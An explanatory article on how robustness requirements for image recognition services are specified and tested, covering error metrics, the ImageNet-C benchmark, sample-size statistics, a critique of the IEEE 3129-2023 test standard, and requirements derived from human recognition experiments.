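# Robustness requirements for image recognition services and how they are set in different deployment settings

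## What a robustness requirement consists of

An image recognition service is software that receives a picture, usually over the internet, and returns labels for what it shows, the locations of objects in it, or a match between two faces. Companies and public bodies use these services to sort photo libraries, check identities, watch roads and screen medical images. The pictures received in daily use are often worse than the ones the developers worked with. They may be blurred, dark, heavily compressed or partly hidden, and occasionally someone alters one to make the service fail. Robustness is the ability to keep performing correctly when the input or the conditions of use change. A robustness requirement specifies the performance a service must keep, the changes under which it must keep it, and the proof needed.

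Robustness requirements can come from a test standard such as IEEE 3129-2023, from a law, or from the buyer of the service. They are often vague. For example, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), gives no metrics or acceptable thresholds. Someone has to supply these, which requires some knowledge of what a service returns.

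### From picture to answer

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Rekognition, a typical image recognition service. According to *DetectLabels*, the reference page for its labelling function, the caller sends a JPEG or PNG file and gets back a list of labels, each with a confidence score between 0 and 100. For many common objects, the response also includes a box around each instance. In the page's example, the labels for a coastal picture are "lighthouse" at 98.5, "rock" at 79.2 and "sea" at 75.1.

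The caller can set a minimum confidence, and the service then drops every label that scores lower. This minimum is the decision threshold, which turns a graded score into a yes or a no. At a minimum of 55, the default on that page, the service returns all three labels, but at 80 it returns only the lighthouse. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* gives the default as 50, so a requirement should state the number and not just "default settings". It should also state the model version, which AWS returns with each response, because AWS updates its labelling models frequently and a threshold that worked well with one version may work less well with the next.

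To see what the threshold does to errors, suppose a harbour authority sends a service 1,000 pictures taken in fog, 200 of which contain a boat. At a threshold of 55 the (invented) results are these:

| | Service reports a boat | Service reports no boat |
|---|---|---|
| Boat in the picture (200) | 180 correct | 20 false negatives |
| No boat in the picture (800) | 40 false positives | 760 correct |

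Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. A false negative is a miss, and the service misses 20 of 200 boats, or 10%. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and the service makes one on 40 of the 800 empty pictures, or 5%. Two other common ratios are recall, the share of real boats that the service finds (90%), and precision, the share of its boat reports that are true (180 of 220, or 82%).

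Accuracy alone can be badly misleading. A service that never reported a boat would be 80% accurate on these pictures. If the authority raises the threshold to 80 and the service then finds 160 boats with only 8 false alarms, accuracy rises to 95.2% even though the number of missed boats doubles.

The use determines which error needs the stricter limit. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system for spotting shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, because losing some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop may prefer high recall and put up with false alerts. In face recognition, the same two errors are called false match and false non-match, and the confidence threshold sets the balance between them. In a 2018 dispute over Amazon's Rekognition, the two sides were in effect arguing about different requirements for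 the same software. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to search for all 535 members of the US Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 wrong matches. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) reproduces Amazon's reply that the default threshold of 80% suits general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99%.

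### Common corruptions and adversarial examples

Fog on a harbour camera is a common corruption, an image change that arises without an attacker. Noise, blur, poor light and compression are others. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated the two mathematically. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label. Corruption robustness is then an average, over corruptions *c* weighted roughly by how often they occur:

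average over *c* of P( *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* )

Adversarial robustness is a worst case, over every small alteration *δ* within a size limit *b*:

minimum over ‖*δ*‖ < *b* of P( *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* )

A model that scores well on robustness to everyday image changes may not score well on robustness to attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a neural network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. However, a defence against attack can also help with everyday changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence against adversarial examples that other researchers had already broken, and found that it made a small model about 41% less likely to change its answer under slight everyday changes. Keeping a model on a remote server does not make it safe from attack. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*,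 note that an attacker who can only query the model can still succeed, because alterations that fool one model often fool another.

Robustness is now usually tested by type of corruption and by severity, a method that comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, ImageNet-C. They took the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions from four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The fog is generated by an algorithm and differs from image to image.

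Their scoring method bears on how to set a pass mark. For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. This puts easy and hard corruptions on a comparable scale. ResNet-50 scored 66% on fog, meaning that it made about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet. It scored 89% on frosted-glass blur and averaged 76.7% over all 15 corruptions. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean pictures (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%), so the two researchers computed a second score from the rise in errors between clean and corrupted pictures. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer errors in fog because it makes fewer errors in general, and corruption raised its error rate about as much as AlexNet's. A requirement can limit either the error rate in fog or the increase in errors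 that fog causes, and a service may pass one test and fail the other. The first limit seems the one for most buyers to insist on, since the harbour cares about how many boats the service misses.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* observes that ImageNet-C contains no occlusion, translation or rotation. A good score is therefore no evidence that a model can recognise half-hidden objects. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, showed that the huge collections of web pictures on which developers now train models already contain blur, fog and compression much like ImageNet-C's, and that recent models' scores on the benchmark have levelled off. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with these corruptions more than a general ability to cope with new ones. They built a replacement from six deliberately artificial distortions,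 such as mosaics and pasted-on stickers, on which models' scores differ far more widely.

That criticism is serious for anyone studying how models generalise, but less so for a harbour authority, which has no reason to mind if the training data included fog. Its narrower concern should be that the provider has tuned the model to one particular method of simulating fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions for this reason, and cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not generalise to other kinds.

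### The six parts

A complete requirement has six parts: the task and its metric, the changes to withstand, the severity of those changes, the pass mark, the statistical confidence, and the operating conditions.

Tamponi and colleagues distinguish the robustness "of what", meaning the performance that has to stay stable, from the robustness "to what", meaning the changes that the system has to withstand. In the list, the task and metric specify "of what", while the changes and their severity specify "to what", within the limits set by the operating conditions. The metric can be any ratio from the table of counts. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) treats robustness as recall in the presence of disturbance, and suggests that every other measure in such a table could become a robustness property in the same way.

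Systems that look alike can need robustness to very different things. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Both studies used the same metric, but neither team would have learned much from the other's test. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers ran six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

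The distinction rests on a more formal definition from Freiesleben and Grote, who treat robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The target must not shift by more than the tolerance under any change to the modifier within the domain. In the harbour case, the target is the rate of missed boats, the modifier is the weather in the picture, the domain is the range of fog that the requirement covers, and the tolerance is the extra misses that the authority will accept. The pass mark expresses that tolerance as a minimum score.

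The word "any" means the definition has to hold at every severity, whereas ImageNet-C averages over severities. A service that finds 99, 98, 97, 93 and 88% of boats at five increasing severities of fog averages 95%, but it misses about one boat in eight in the thickest fog. A requirement should specify whether it applies to the average or to each severity.

Operating conditions are the places, light, weather, cameras and people for which the provider declares the service fit. They limit the range of inputs a requirement has to cover. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that safety engineers cannot derive requirements for camera-based AI in the traditional way, hazard by hazard, because the range of possible inputs is open-ended. It proposes bounding the environmental and system conditions first, then defining the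 variations within them. Providers already declare some of these limits. For example, AWS warns that it has not tested one of Rekognition's video functions on black-and-white or infrared footage or in extreme lighting.

"Of what" and "to what" describe how the service actually behaves. A tester sees only a sample of that behaviour. Statistical confidence, which neither term covers, describes how far that sample can be trusted.

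### Rewriting "works in fog"

"The service works in fog" is a requirement that no test could show a service to have failed. A version that the harbour authority could test, with illustrative numbers, might read:

- Task and metric: the service returns the label "boat" for every picture containing a boat at least 45 pixels across. The metrics are the share of such pictures it misses and the share of boatless pictures for which it reports a boat, at a threshold of 55 and with a named model version.
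- Changes: natural fog, with no rain on the lens and no deliberate alteration.
- Severity: visibility between 100 and 500 metres on the harbour's own sensor.
- Pass mark: at most 5% of boats missed and at most 5% false reports.
- Statistical confidence: 95% for each of the two limits, from 300 independent pictures with a boat and 300 without.
- Operating conditions: daylight, the harbour's fixed cameras, 1600 × 900 pixels, JPEG.

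The 45-pixel figure follows AWS's rule of thumb that the smallest object should measure at least 5% of the picture's shorter side. The authority should have someone who knows the harbour choose most of the other numbers. If visibility on the pilots' worst days is 50 metres, this requirement explicitly excludes those days.

Testing the severity line is a persistent problem. Software can add fog to clear pictures at five exact settings, but those settings do not correspond to metres of visibility. Real fog looks right, but testers cannot control when it arrives. *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a guide for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, rejects both artificial images and new images made by changing real ones, on the ground that they gain experimental control but lose realism. By that rule, ImageNet-C would not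 count as evidence. This seems too strict for development, where a provider needs thousands of foggy pictures quickly and wants to know which change causes the errors. The rule is closer to right for the final proof, so the harbour requirement specifies natural fog.

### How much a test can prove

Suppose a service makes no mistakes at all in a test. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since the test may simply have missed the hard cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent pictures all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the term ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So

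*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who report operations without complications, for any series of more than 30 patients. The rule applies equally well to images. Testing 300 images without a failure supports a failure rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million requires 3 million images without a failure.

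A service can miss some boats and still pass the test, but fewer than people tend to expect. To show with 95% confidence that the service misses fewer than 5% of boats, the harbour authority can accept at most 8 misses in its 300 pictures, an observed rate of 2.7%, by the exact binomial calculation. Fifteen misses, exactly 5%, would not show this. For measuring an error rate rather than bounding it, *Biometric Testing Best Practices* gives a "Rule of 30", which says that after at least 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the observed one. At that confidence, 30 errors in 3,000 trials indicate a true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%.

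All of this assumes independent trials, and image tests easily violate that assumption. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that ten samples from each of a hundred people give less certainty than one sample from each of a thousand. Similarly, three hundred frames of the same ferry on one foggy morning give little more certainty than one picture. The 75 versions of each photograph in ImageNet-C are not independent either. The authority would get a better test from pictures of many boats in many different fogs, which could take more than one winter to collect.

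Labelling errors also make very low failure rates hard to verify by testing. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* cautions that errors in collecting data may easily exceed those of the device under test. If labellers get one picture in a thousand wrong, 3 million test pictures will contain about 3,000 wrong labels, and a test for one failure in a million will mostly measure the labellers' mistakes. Claims of such low failure rates need some other kind of support, such as a second, independent safeguard.

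The 3/*n* rule does not cover attacks, however large the test, because it applies only to pictures drawn at random from the operating conditions, and attackers choose their pictures. A service could pass on 3 million ordinary pictures and fail on the first one an attacker prepares. Requirements about adversarial examples therefore have to name the attacks, their strength and what the attacker knows, and a pass covers only attacks that fit that description.

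### Why the pass mark is not enough

The pass mark is the part of a requirement that people quote, and it is the easiest to meet by changing the other parts. Two providers could both truthfully advertise "95% in fog". The first is quoting accuracy on pictures that are mostly empty water. In the harbour example, a service with that accuracy at the higher threshold missed one boat in five. The second is quoting recall, which is the right metric, but measured it on 20 pictures and found 19 of the 20 boats. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of more than 21%.

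Even a sound figure from a large test holds only for the conditions tested. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* says of lighting and other disturbances that results from one such environment "will not be translatable to other environments". Comparing pass marks alone can also give the wrong order of difficulty. Finding 80% of boats at a visibility of 100 metres may well be harder than finding 99% at 900 metres, but a buyer who saw only the percentages would pick the second service even for use at 100 metres.

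## The IEEE 3129-2023 test standard for recognition services

A buyer who does not want to write a requirement from scratch can look for a published standard. The closest match for an image recognition service is the *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition*, numbered IEEE 3129-2023 and published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. It explains in some detail how to run a robustness test, but it contains no pass mark.

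### Origin and scope

IEEE authorised the project in November 2021 and published the standard, which is voluntary, on 2 June 2023. Qing An chaired the working group, which had twelve member organisations. Five were Chinese companies (Alibaba, Alipay, the car maker Changan, the face recognition firm Cloudwalk and RealAI), six were Chinese universities or research institutes, and one was Microsoft. Some of these companies sell the kind of service that the standard is meant to test, which is normal for an industry standard but is relevant to the question of who chooses the tests.

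The standard covers black-box tests of services that customers reach through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The tester sends pictures and sees only the answers, not the model or its training data. An advantage is that this tests the service as customers get it, including any resizing or compression before a picture reaches the model. The tester still partly depends on the provider, because an outside laboratory generally needs the provider's permission (clause 4.4) and the tester has to get the service's list of labels from the provider (clause 4.7.6.1).

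Clause 1.3 distinguishes "shall", which marks what a tester must do to conform, from "should", which marks a recommendation. Much of the standard is only recommended, including the scoring formulas and the number of test pictures.

### From plan to report

Clause 4.5 defines three roles. The requester asks for the test, the tester runs it, and the provider supplies the service. In the harbour example, the authority could be the requester and an independent laboratory could be the tester. A provider may also request and run a test of its own service, which is called self-evaluation in clause 4.4.

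The evaluation has four mandatory stages (clause 4.6): a plan, a corruption test, an adversarial test and a report. In the plan, the requester and tester agree on the source of the images, the types and strengths of the corruptions and attacks, and settings such as the decision threshold. The tester must then run every corruption in the plan (clause 4.7.2), and so cannot drop one after seeing its results.

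Fixing the threshold in advance matters as much. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures. They chose each detector's threshold once, on clear pictures, and kept it for every corruption, because a search team cannot retune its software for each change in the weather. If a tester picks a new threshold for each corruption, the results do not describe the service customers will use.

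Clause 5.1 recommends testing with at least 10,000 clean images, which can come from a public collection such as ImageNet, from the web, or from the tester's or requester's own files. If the images are independent and the service gets 90% of them right, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. That precision applies only to overall accuracy, so a harbour authority would learn very little about how well the service recognises boats. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so an even sample of 10,000 contains ten images of each, and ten correct answers out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of 26% for that category.

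The tester then applies each chosen corruption to all the clean pictures. Clause 4.2.1 lists five families:

- Noise: random variation in brightness or colour.
- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera or a fast zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight.
- Digital changes: altered contrast, geometric distortion, pixelation and compression.
- Masking: a randomly placed cover over part of the picture.

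The first four follow ImageNet-C, and masking adds a corruption that benchmark lacks. Algorithms generate all the corrupted pictures, on the ground that real disturbances are difficult to control. The British guide to biometric testing takes the opposite approach. The tester applies only one corruption to each picture (clause 4.7), which makes it easy to see which change causes the errors. But the harbour's pictures at dusk in fog are both dark and hazy, and a service that handles either change alone could still fail when they occur together.

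Clause 5.3 adds style transfer, in which software redraws a photograph as a sketch or an oil painting, or in the style of Picasso or Mondrian. This seems relevant to few services other than those that tag artwork.

The adversarial test uses two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the tester prepares altered pictures using another model and sends them to the service. In a query attack, the tester sends many variants of a picture and uses the answers to choose the next variant. For query attacks, clause 5.4 requires the tester to calculate the success rate and the average number of queries, up to a fixed maximum. The number of queries is useful to a provider because it can limit how many similar pictures one customer sends. Annex A names 28 attacks, and the newest with a date in the bibliography is from 2021. If a service withstood all of them in 2026, that would show little about its resistance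 to newer attacks.

Running every test the standard offers would take a very large number of calls to the service. The example evaluation in Annex B has 16 corruptions and four styles. With 10,000 pictures and five severities for each corruption, it would require 840,000 calls. Just one query-based attack with a maximum of 1,000 queries per picture could add another 10 million. Most requesters will want to test less than this, which the standard allows.

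The test report must name the service and the tester, describe each test, and give the source of the images, the metrics, all the settings and the results. The tester also supplies what the requester needs to repeat the evaluation. The standard does not require anyone to publish the report.

### The three scores

Write *M* for the number of clean pictures and *N* for the number of corruptions. Let *r*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the service answers correctly for picture *i* with corruption *j*, and 0 if it does not. Let *r*(*i*, 0) be the same for the clean picture. In this notation, the formulas in clause 4.7 are:

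Accuracy = (1/*M*) × Σᵢ *r*(*i*, 0)

Robustness to corruption *j*: *R*(*j*) = (1/*M*) × Σᵢ *r*(*i*, *j*)

Average robustness = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ *R*(*j*)

Worst-case robustness = (1/*M*) × Σᵢ [*r*(*i*, 1) × *r*(*i*, 2) × … × *r*(*i*, *N*)]

The product in the last line is 1 for a picture only if the service recognises it correctly under every corruption tested, so worst-case robustness is the share of such pictures. The same formulas apply to attacks.

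Suppose a tester applies five corruptions to 10,000 pictures and the service gets 90% right under each. The average is then 90%. The worst case depends on which pictures fail:

| Pictures that fail | Pictures that fail at least once | Average robustness | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 under every corruption | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| A random 1,000 under each corruption | about 4,100 | 90% | about 59% |
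| A different 1,000 under each corruption | 5,000 | 90% | 50% |

The worst case is at most the lowest single score, here 90%, and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, here 100% − 5 × 10% = 50%. The middle row is 0.9⁵.

Where a service falls in this range can help its provider diagnose the failures. If the service fails on the same pictures under every corruption, the problem is probably in those pictures, which may show very small objects or have wrong labels. If it fails on different pictures under each corruption, each corruption is causing errors of its own.

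Which score matters most to a buyer depends on who controls the changes to the image. At the harbour, nobody chooses the weather and a typical picture arrives once, so the score for each kind of weather is the most informative. On a website that filters banned images, someone whose upload is blocked can blur, crop or compress it and try again until one version gets through. The worst-case score is therefore much closer to the filter's actual performance.

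"Worst case" here means the worst of the listed changes, not the worst alteration an attacker could find. It also differs from the score for the most damaging corruption. Scores of 98, 97, 96, 95 and 64% under five corruptions also average 90%. A buyer should therefore ask for every *R*(*j*), which the tester must calculate anyway to get the average.

IEEE treats the worst-case score as optional. Clause 4.7 includes it among the metrics that testers "should" use, but clause 4.7.4 describes it only as something that "may be useful". The formulas have no term for severity, although clause 5.2 recommends testing at several severities. A tester may average over them, report them separately or treat each as its own corruption, and these choices can give quite different worst-case scores.

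### What counts as a correct answer

All of these scores depend on *r*(*i*, *j*), and the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct is negotiable. Clause 4.7.6 gives the example of a picture with two labels, "ball games" from a general list and "baseball" from a more specific one. From the general list, the service returns "ball games" at 60% confidence and "running" at 40%. From the specific list, it returns "baseball" at 70% and "golfball" at 40%.

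The same response from the service can count as correct or wrong, depending on the tester's rules. If the tester takes the most confident answer from each list, both answers are right and the picture counts as correct. If the tester accepts only answers above 65% confidence, "ball games" is excluded and the general list counts as wrong. The picture then counts as correct only if one right list is enough.

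Two of the permitted rules favour services that return many labels. The tester may count an answer as correct if the true label is among the top *K*, or above the threshold, and wrong labels returned with it do not lower the score. A service that labelled every harbour picture "boat", "buoy", "bird" and "wave" would score well under such a rule. None of the metrics counts false positives separately, so a requester who cares about false alarms has to add that count.

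For services that draw boxes around objects, the tester compares each box with the true box by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The parties choose how much overlap is enough.

### A requirements standard without a pass mark

The standard mostly specifies how to test, although according to clause 1.1, reproduced in full by the AI Standards Hub, a British database of AI standards, it "specifies robustness requirements". Its only performance requirement, in clause 4.1, is that a service "shall demonstrate the ability to maintain its performance" against corruptions and attacks. It sets no required level, either in general or for particular applications. Testers could therefore write a fully conforming report on a service whose accuracy falls from 92% on clean pictures to 91% in fog, and also on one whose accuracy falls from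 92% to 30%.

Set against the six parts of a complete requirement, the division of labour looks like this:

| Part | What IEEE 3129 provides | What the requester and tester decide |
|---|---|---|
| Task and metric | Share of pictures answered correctly | The rule for a correct answer; the threshold |
| Changes | A menu, and a duty to test both corruptions and attacks | Which corruptions, styles and attacks |
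| Severity | Advice to use several | Which ones; the size limit for attacks |
| Pass mark | Nothing | Whether to have one, and at what level |
| Statistical confidence | Advice to use 10,000 pictures | The actual number and their source |
| Operating conditions | Nothing | Whatever their choice of pictures implies |

There is a reasonable case for leaving this much open. Clause 4.1 gives face recognition and plant recognition as examples of services in scope, and no single pass mark could suit both a border gate and a gardening app. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, separate standards that set requirements from procedures that test whether a system meets them, and class IEEE 3129 as a test procedure. On that view, a law, an industry body or a contract should set the required level, and the complaint about the missing pass mark is a complaint about the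 wording of clause 1.1. Stefanidou, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025), in *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards*, surveyed 21 standards and drafts, including this one. They favour separate standards for each sector because operating constraints differ, and warn that too much standardisation could hold back innovation.

A universal pass mark would also be technically flawed because different corruptions at the same severity are not equally hard to handle. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, simulated smoke and simulated dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39% of the people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust. A rule such as "80% at severity 3" would be lenient for some corruptions and close to impossible to meet for others.

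### What the open choices cost

Evaluations under IEEE 3129 are comparable only when testers choose the same corruptions, severities, attacks and correctness rules, so the standard does not guarantee the comparability that Agarwal and Nene expect from such test procedures. Stefanidou and colleagues name the variety of assessment methods as a cause of inconsistent performance reports, and IEEE 3129 permits much of that variety by leaving these choices to the tester.

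The choice of corruption alone can decide the result of a robustness test. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, two researchers at a high school, tested three detectors on two collections of drone pictures. On one collection, the detectors missed at most 11% of the people they had found in clear pictures when rain was simulated, but all of them in the darkest of three simulated low-light settings, which the researchers compare to dim dusk. Real night pictures gave a similar result, with only 2 of 759 people found in 300 pictures. The researchers did not use IEEE 3129, but a provider of such a detector could run a corruption test that conforms to the standard and includes rain but not darkness.

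Averages make this easier, because adding easy tests raises them. Suppose a detector keeps 89% of its performance in rain and none in darkness, for an average of about 45%. If the provider adds four more tests as easy as the rain test, the average rises to about 74%, although the detector is no better. The worst-case score stays at zero however many easy tests the provider adds, so buyers have good reason to insist on that score. It offers no protection, however, if the provider leaves out the hard test.

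Testing at a few preselected severities can also miss robustness problems, as *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found by comparing such tests with tests across a continuous range. The standard does not tie severity to visibility in metres or to what a person could still recognise, so two requesters who both ask for "fog at three severities" might mean very different things.

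Adversarial test results are probably the least comparable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* criticises published attack tests for unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets, which can create a false sense of security. Clause 5.4 refers testers to open-source attack software and leaves them to set the maximum number of queries. A provider that sets the maximum at 100 will usually report fewer successful attacks than one that sets it at 10,000.

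The standard's main safeguard against easy tests is negotiation. A customer who requests a test has an incentive to ask for hard ones. A provider that tests its own service has no one to negotiate with, and it can run a private trial before writing the plan. The duty to report all settings still helps, because an expert who reads the whole report will notice if, for example, the fog was thin, but a customer who sees only a percentage in a sales brochure will not.

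It therefore seems defensible that the standard sets no pass mark, but the lack of a default test is harder to justify. IEEE could have required every report to include one fixed set of corruptions, severities and correctness rules, along with any other tests the parties wanted. Buyers could then have compared services without IEEE having to decide how good a service must be. Annex B comes close to such a set, but it is only an example and specifies no severities.

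### Use so far, and related projects

There seems to be no detailed critique of IEEE 3129 and no public report of a service tested under it. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists the standard but gives no use cases. Companies may well have used it privately, since nothing obliges them to publish. The academic works that mention it mostly list or classify it. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, judge it only partly relevant to industrial AI because it is limited to images. For models that work on sensor readings, they recommend using several metrics at once, ideally with acceptance thresholds set in advance.

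*Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026), written for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices, omits IEEE 3129. Its search covered the international bodies ISO and IEC and the European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, but not IEEE. The omission is therefore not evidence about the standard's quality, though it does suggest limited influence in Europe. From the 886 standards collected, the review selected two for close study, both from the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Like IEEE 3129, neither would give the harbour authority a pass mark. Windmann and colleagues describe the second as emphasising formal verification and worst-case guarantees that are not broadly applicable to typical industrial uses.

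IEEE lists the standard as active, and no revision is under way. IEEE shows no current project for the working group, which has since produced a similar standard for language services, IEEE 3168-2024. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, so the current text could remain unchanged until 2033.

Other IEEE groups are working on some of the gaps. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models for Computer Vision*, a project authorised in 2022, is to cover how testers select tests and decide that they have tested enough. IEEE's *Standard for Test Technical Requirements of Image Recognition Algorithms* covers only the spotting of hazards to power lines and is to include how testers judge the results. A project on industrial machine vision, which IEEE authorised in December 2025, contrasts most sharply with IEEE 3129-2023. Factory inspection is a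 narrow enough task for the committee to plan yes-or-no requirements with defined thresholds, for example for false accept and false reject rates, and pass-or-fail tests.

China also has a more specialised document, the *Robustness evaluation specification for artificial intelligence systems for content security detection* (2023), which CFEII, an electronics industry federation, issued six months after IEEE 3129 appeared. Its first part covers images and sorts the test samples into grades, which addresses the problem of tests varying in difficulty more directly than negotiation does.

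### Filling in the blanks

The harbour authority could still make good use of IEEE 3129 as a form to complete. The authority's contract might name fog, motion blur and compression as the corruptions and require a separate score for each one at each of five severities. The authority would need to add its limits on missed boats and false reports. It should also supply the pictures or have the laboratory collect them at the harbour, because pictures from the web would come from other cameras. If the service passed in simulated fog, the authority would still want a smaller test in natural fog before accepting it.

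The scores for individual corruptions are the most useful output for a provider, because they show which corruptions need work and whether improving performance on one has worsened it on another. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on moderately dark pictures and then tested them at the darkest setting, which they had kept out of the training. The share of people detected at that setting rose from zero to between 6 and 19%. How much performance the detectors lost under other conditions depended on the type of detector. The retraining did not help on the real night pictures.

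## Requirements derived from what people can still recognise

IEEE 3129 leaves the severity of each corruption and the pass mark to whoever orders and runs the test. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed a way to set both by experiment. They show people pictures with increasing frost, blur or noise to find the point where people start making more mistakes. Up to that point, they argue, a system that does a person's job should not make more mistakes either. They designed the method for self-driving cars, but it would also work for a recognition service behind an API because it uses only the system's answers.

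### A score for visual change

The settings of a corruption are a poor guide to its severity. Brightening a dark picture can make a car easier to see, while the same setting can wash out a car in a picture that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the effect on each picture with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing formula for predicting how good a picture looks to people. VIF estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the altered picture and divides it by the amount available in the original. It equals 1 for an unchanged picture, approaches 0 for a ruined one, and exceeds 1 if the change improves the picture. The visual-change score, written Δᵥ, is then

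Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise

A separate formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether a change is visible at all. On one ImageNet photograph, a barely perceptible layer of frost scores 0.005, and two much heavier layers score 0.71 and 0.96.

The VIF score suits changes that weaken the picture's signal or add random noise, such as blur, frost and altered contrast, but not geometric changes such as rotation. It also requires the original picture for comparison. A photograph taken in real fog has no fog-free original, so the score works only for changes made by software.

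### Choosing the changes from a hazard checklist

Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong in computer vision, to decide which changes to test. Its entries cover the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the object, the observer (usually a camera) and the algorithm. Each entry combines a property with a guide word for how that property might go wrong. Entry 1018, for example, concerns the camera's focus and corresponds to defocus blur. The researchers removed entries that a change to a single picture cannot represent, such as those about timing or the number of cameras, leaving 954 of the 1,470.

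They then went through 50 image changes from two software collections, one of them ImageNet-C, and matched 45 to a hazard on the checklist. Of these, 31 could vary continuously in strength. They kept one change per checklist entry, which left eight: shifted RGB colour values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

This gives a reason for every change in the test, unlike the IEEE menu. But the selection started from existing software, so the test could not include a hazard for which nobody had written an image filter. Eight changes are also very few for 954 entries. The eight do not include fog, so the harbour authority would have to add it.

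### Keeping answers correct and keeping them the same

The method produces two requirements for each change. *Correctness-preservation* requires that the system be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals, for all changes up to a limit *t*c:

accuracy (altered pictures with Δᵥ ≤ *t*c) ≥ accuracy (originals)

*Prediction-preservation* requires that the system keep giving the same answer, right or wrong, up to a limit *t*p:

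share of answers unchanged (Δᵥ ≤ *t*p) ≥ share of answers unchanged (the least-altered pictures)

The comparison is with the least-altered pictures because even a tiny change flips a few answers, so 100% might be unattainable.

Testing correctness-preservation requires labelled images, since someone has to know what each picture shows. To test prediction-preservation, the harbour authority could take thousands of unlabelled pictures from its archive, blur them with software, and count how often the service's answer changes.

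Checking whether predictions stay the same under corruption can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy. Corruption can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so overall accuracy may barely change. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in models that take both pictures and text. Stronger corruption did more damage to answers that had been right, but it also pushed some wrong answers towards the right one, which the study interprets as instability rather than robustness. But a service that returned "boat" for every picture would have perfect prediction-preservation, so the check is of little use without a labelled test.

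Neither requirement sets a minimum accuracy, because both compare the system's results on changed pictures with its own results on the originals. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the network ResNet50 gets one of three original pictures right and a third of the brightened versions, so it meets the correctness requirement. Human performance determines how severe the changes get, but a buyer still has to add a minimum accuracy on the original pictures.

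### The experiment

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise to limit further processing in the brain, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". The short exposure is meant to make the comparison with a machine fair. The eight changes each had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each image, which gave 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, and the researchers discarded results from people who failed qualification tests or attention checks.

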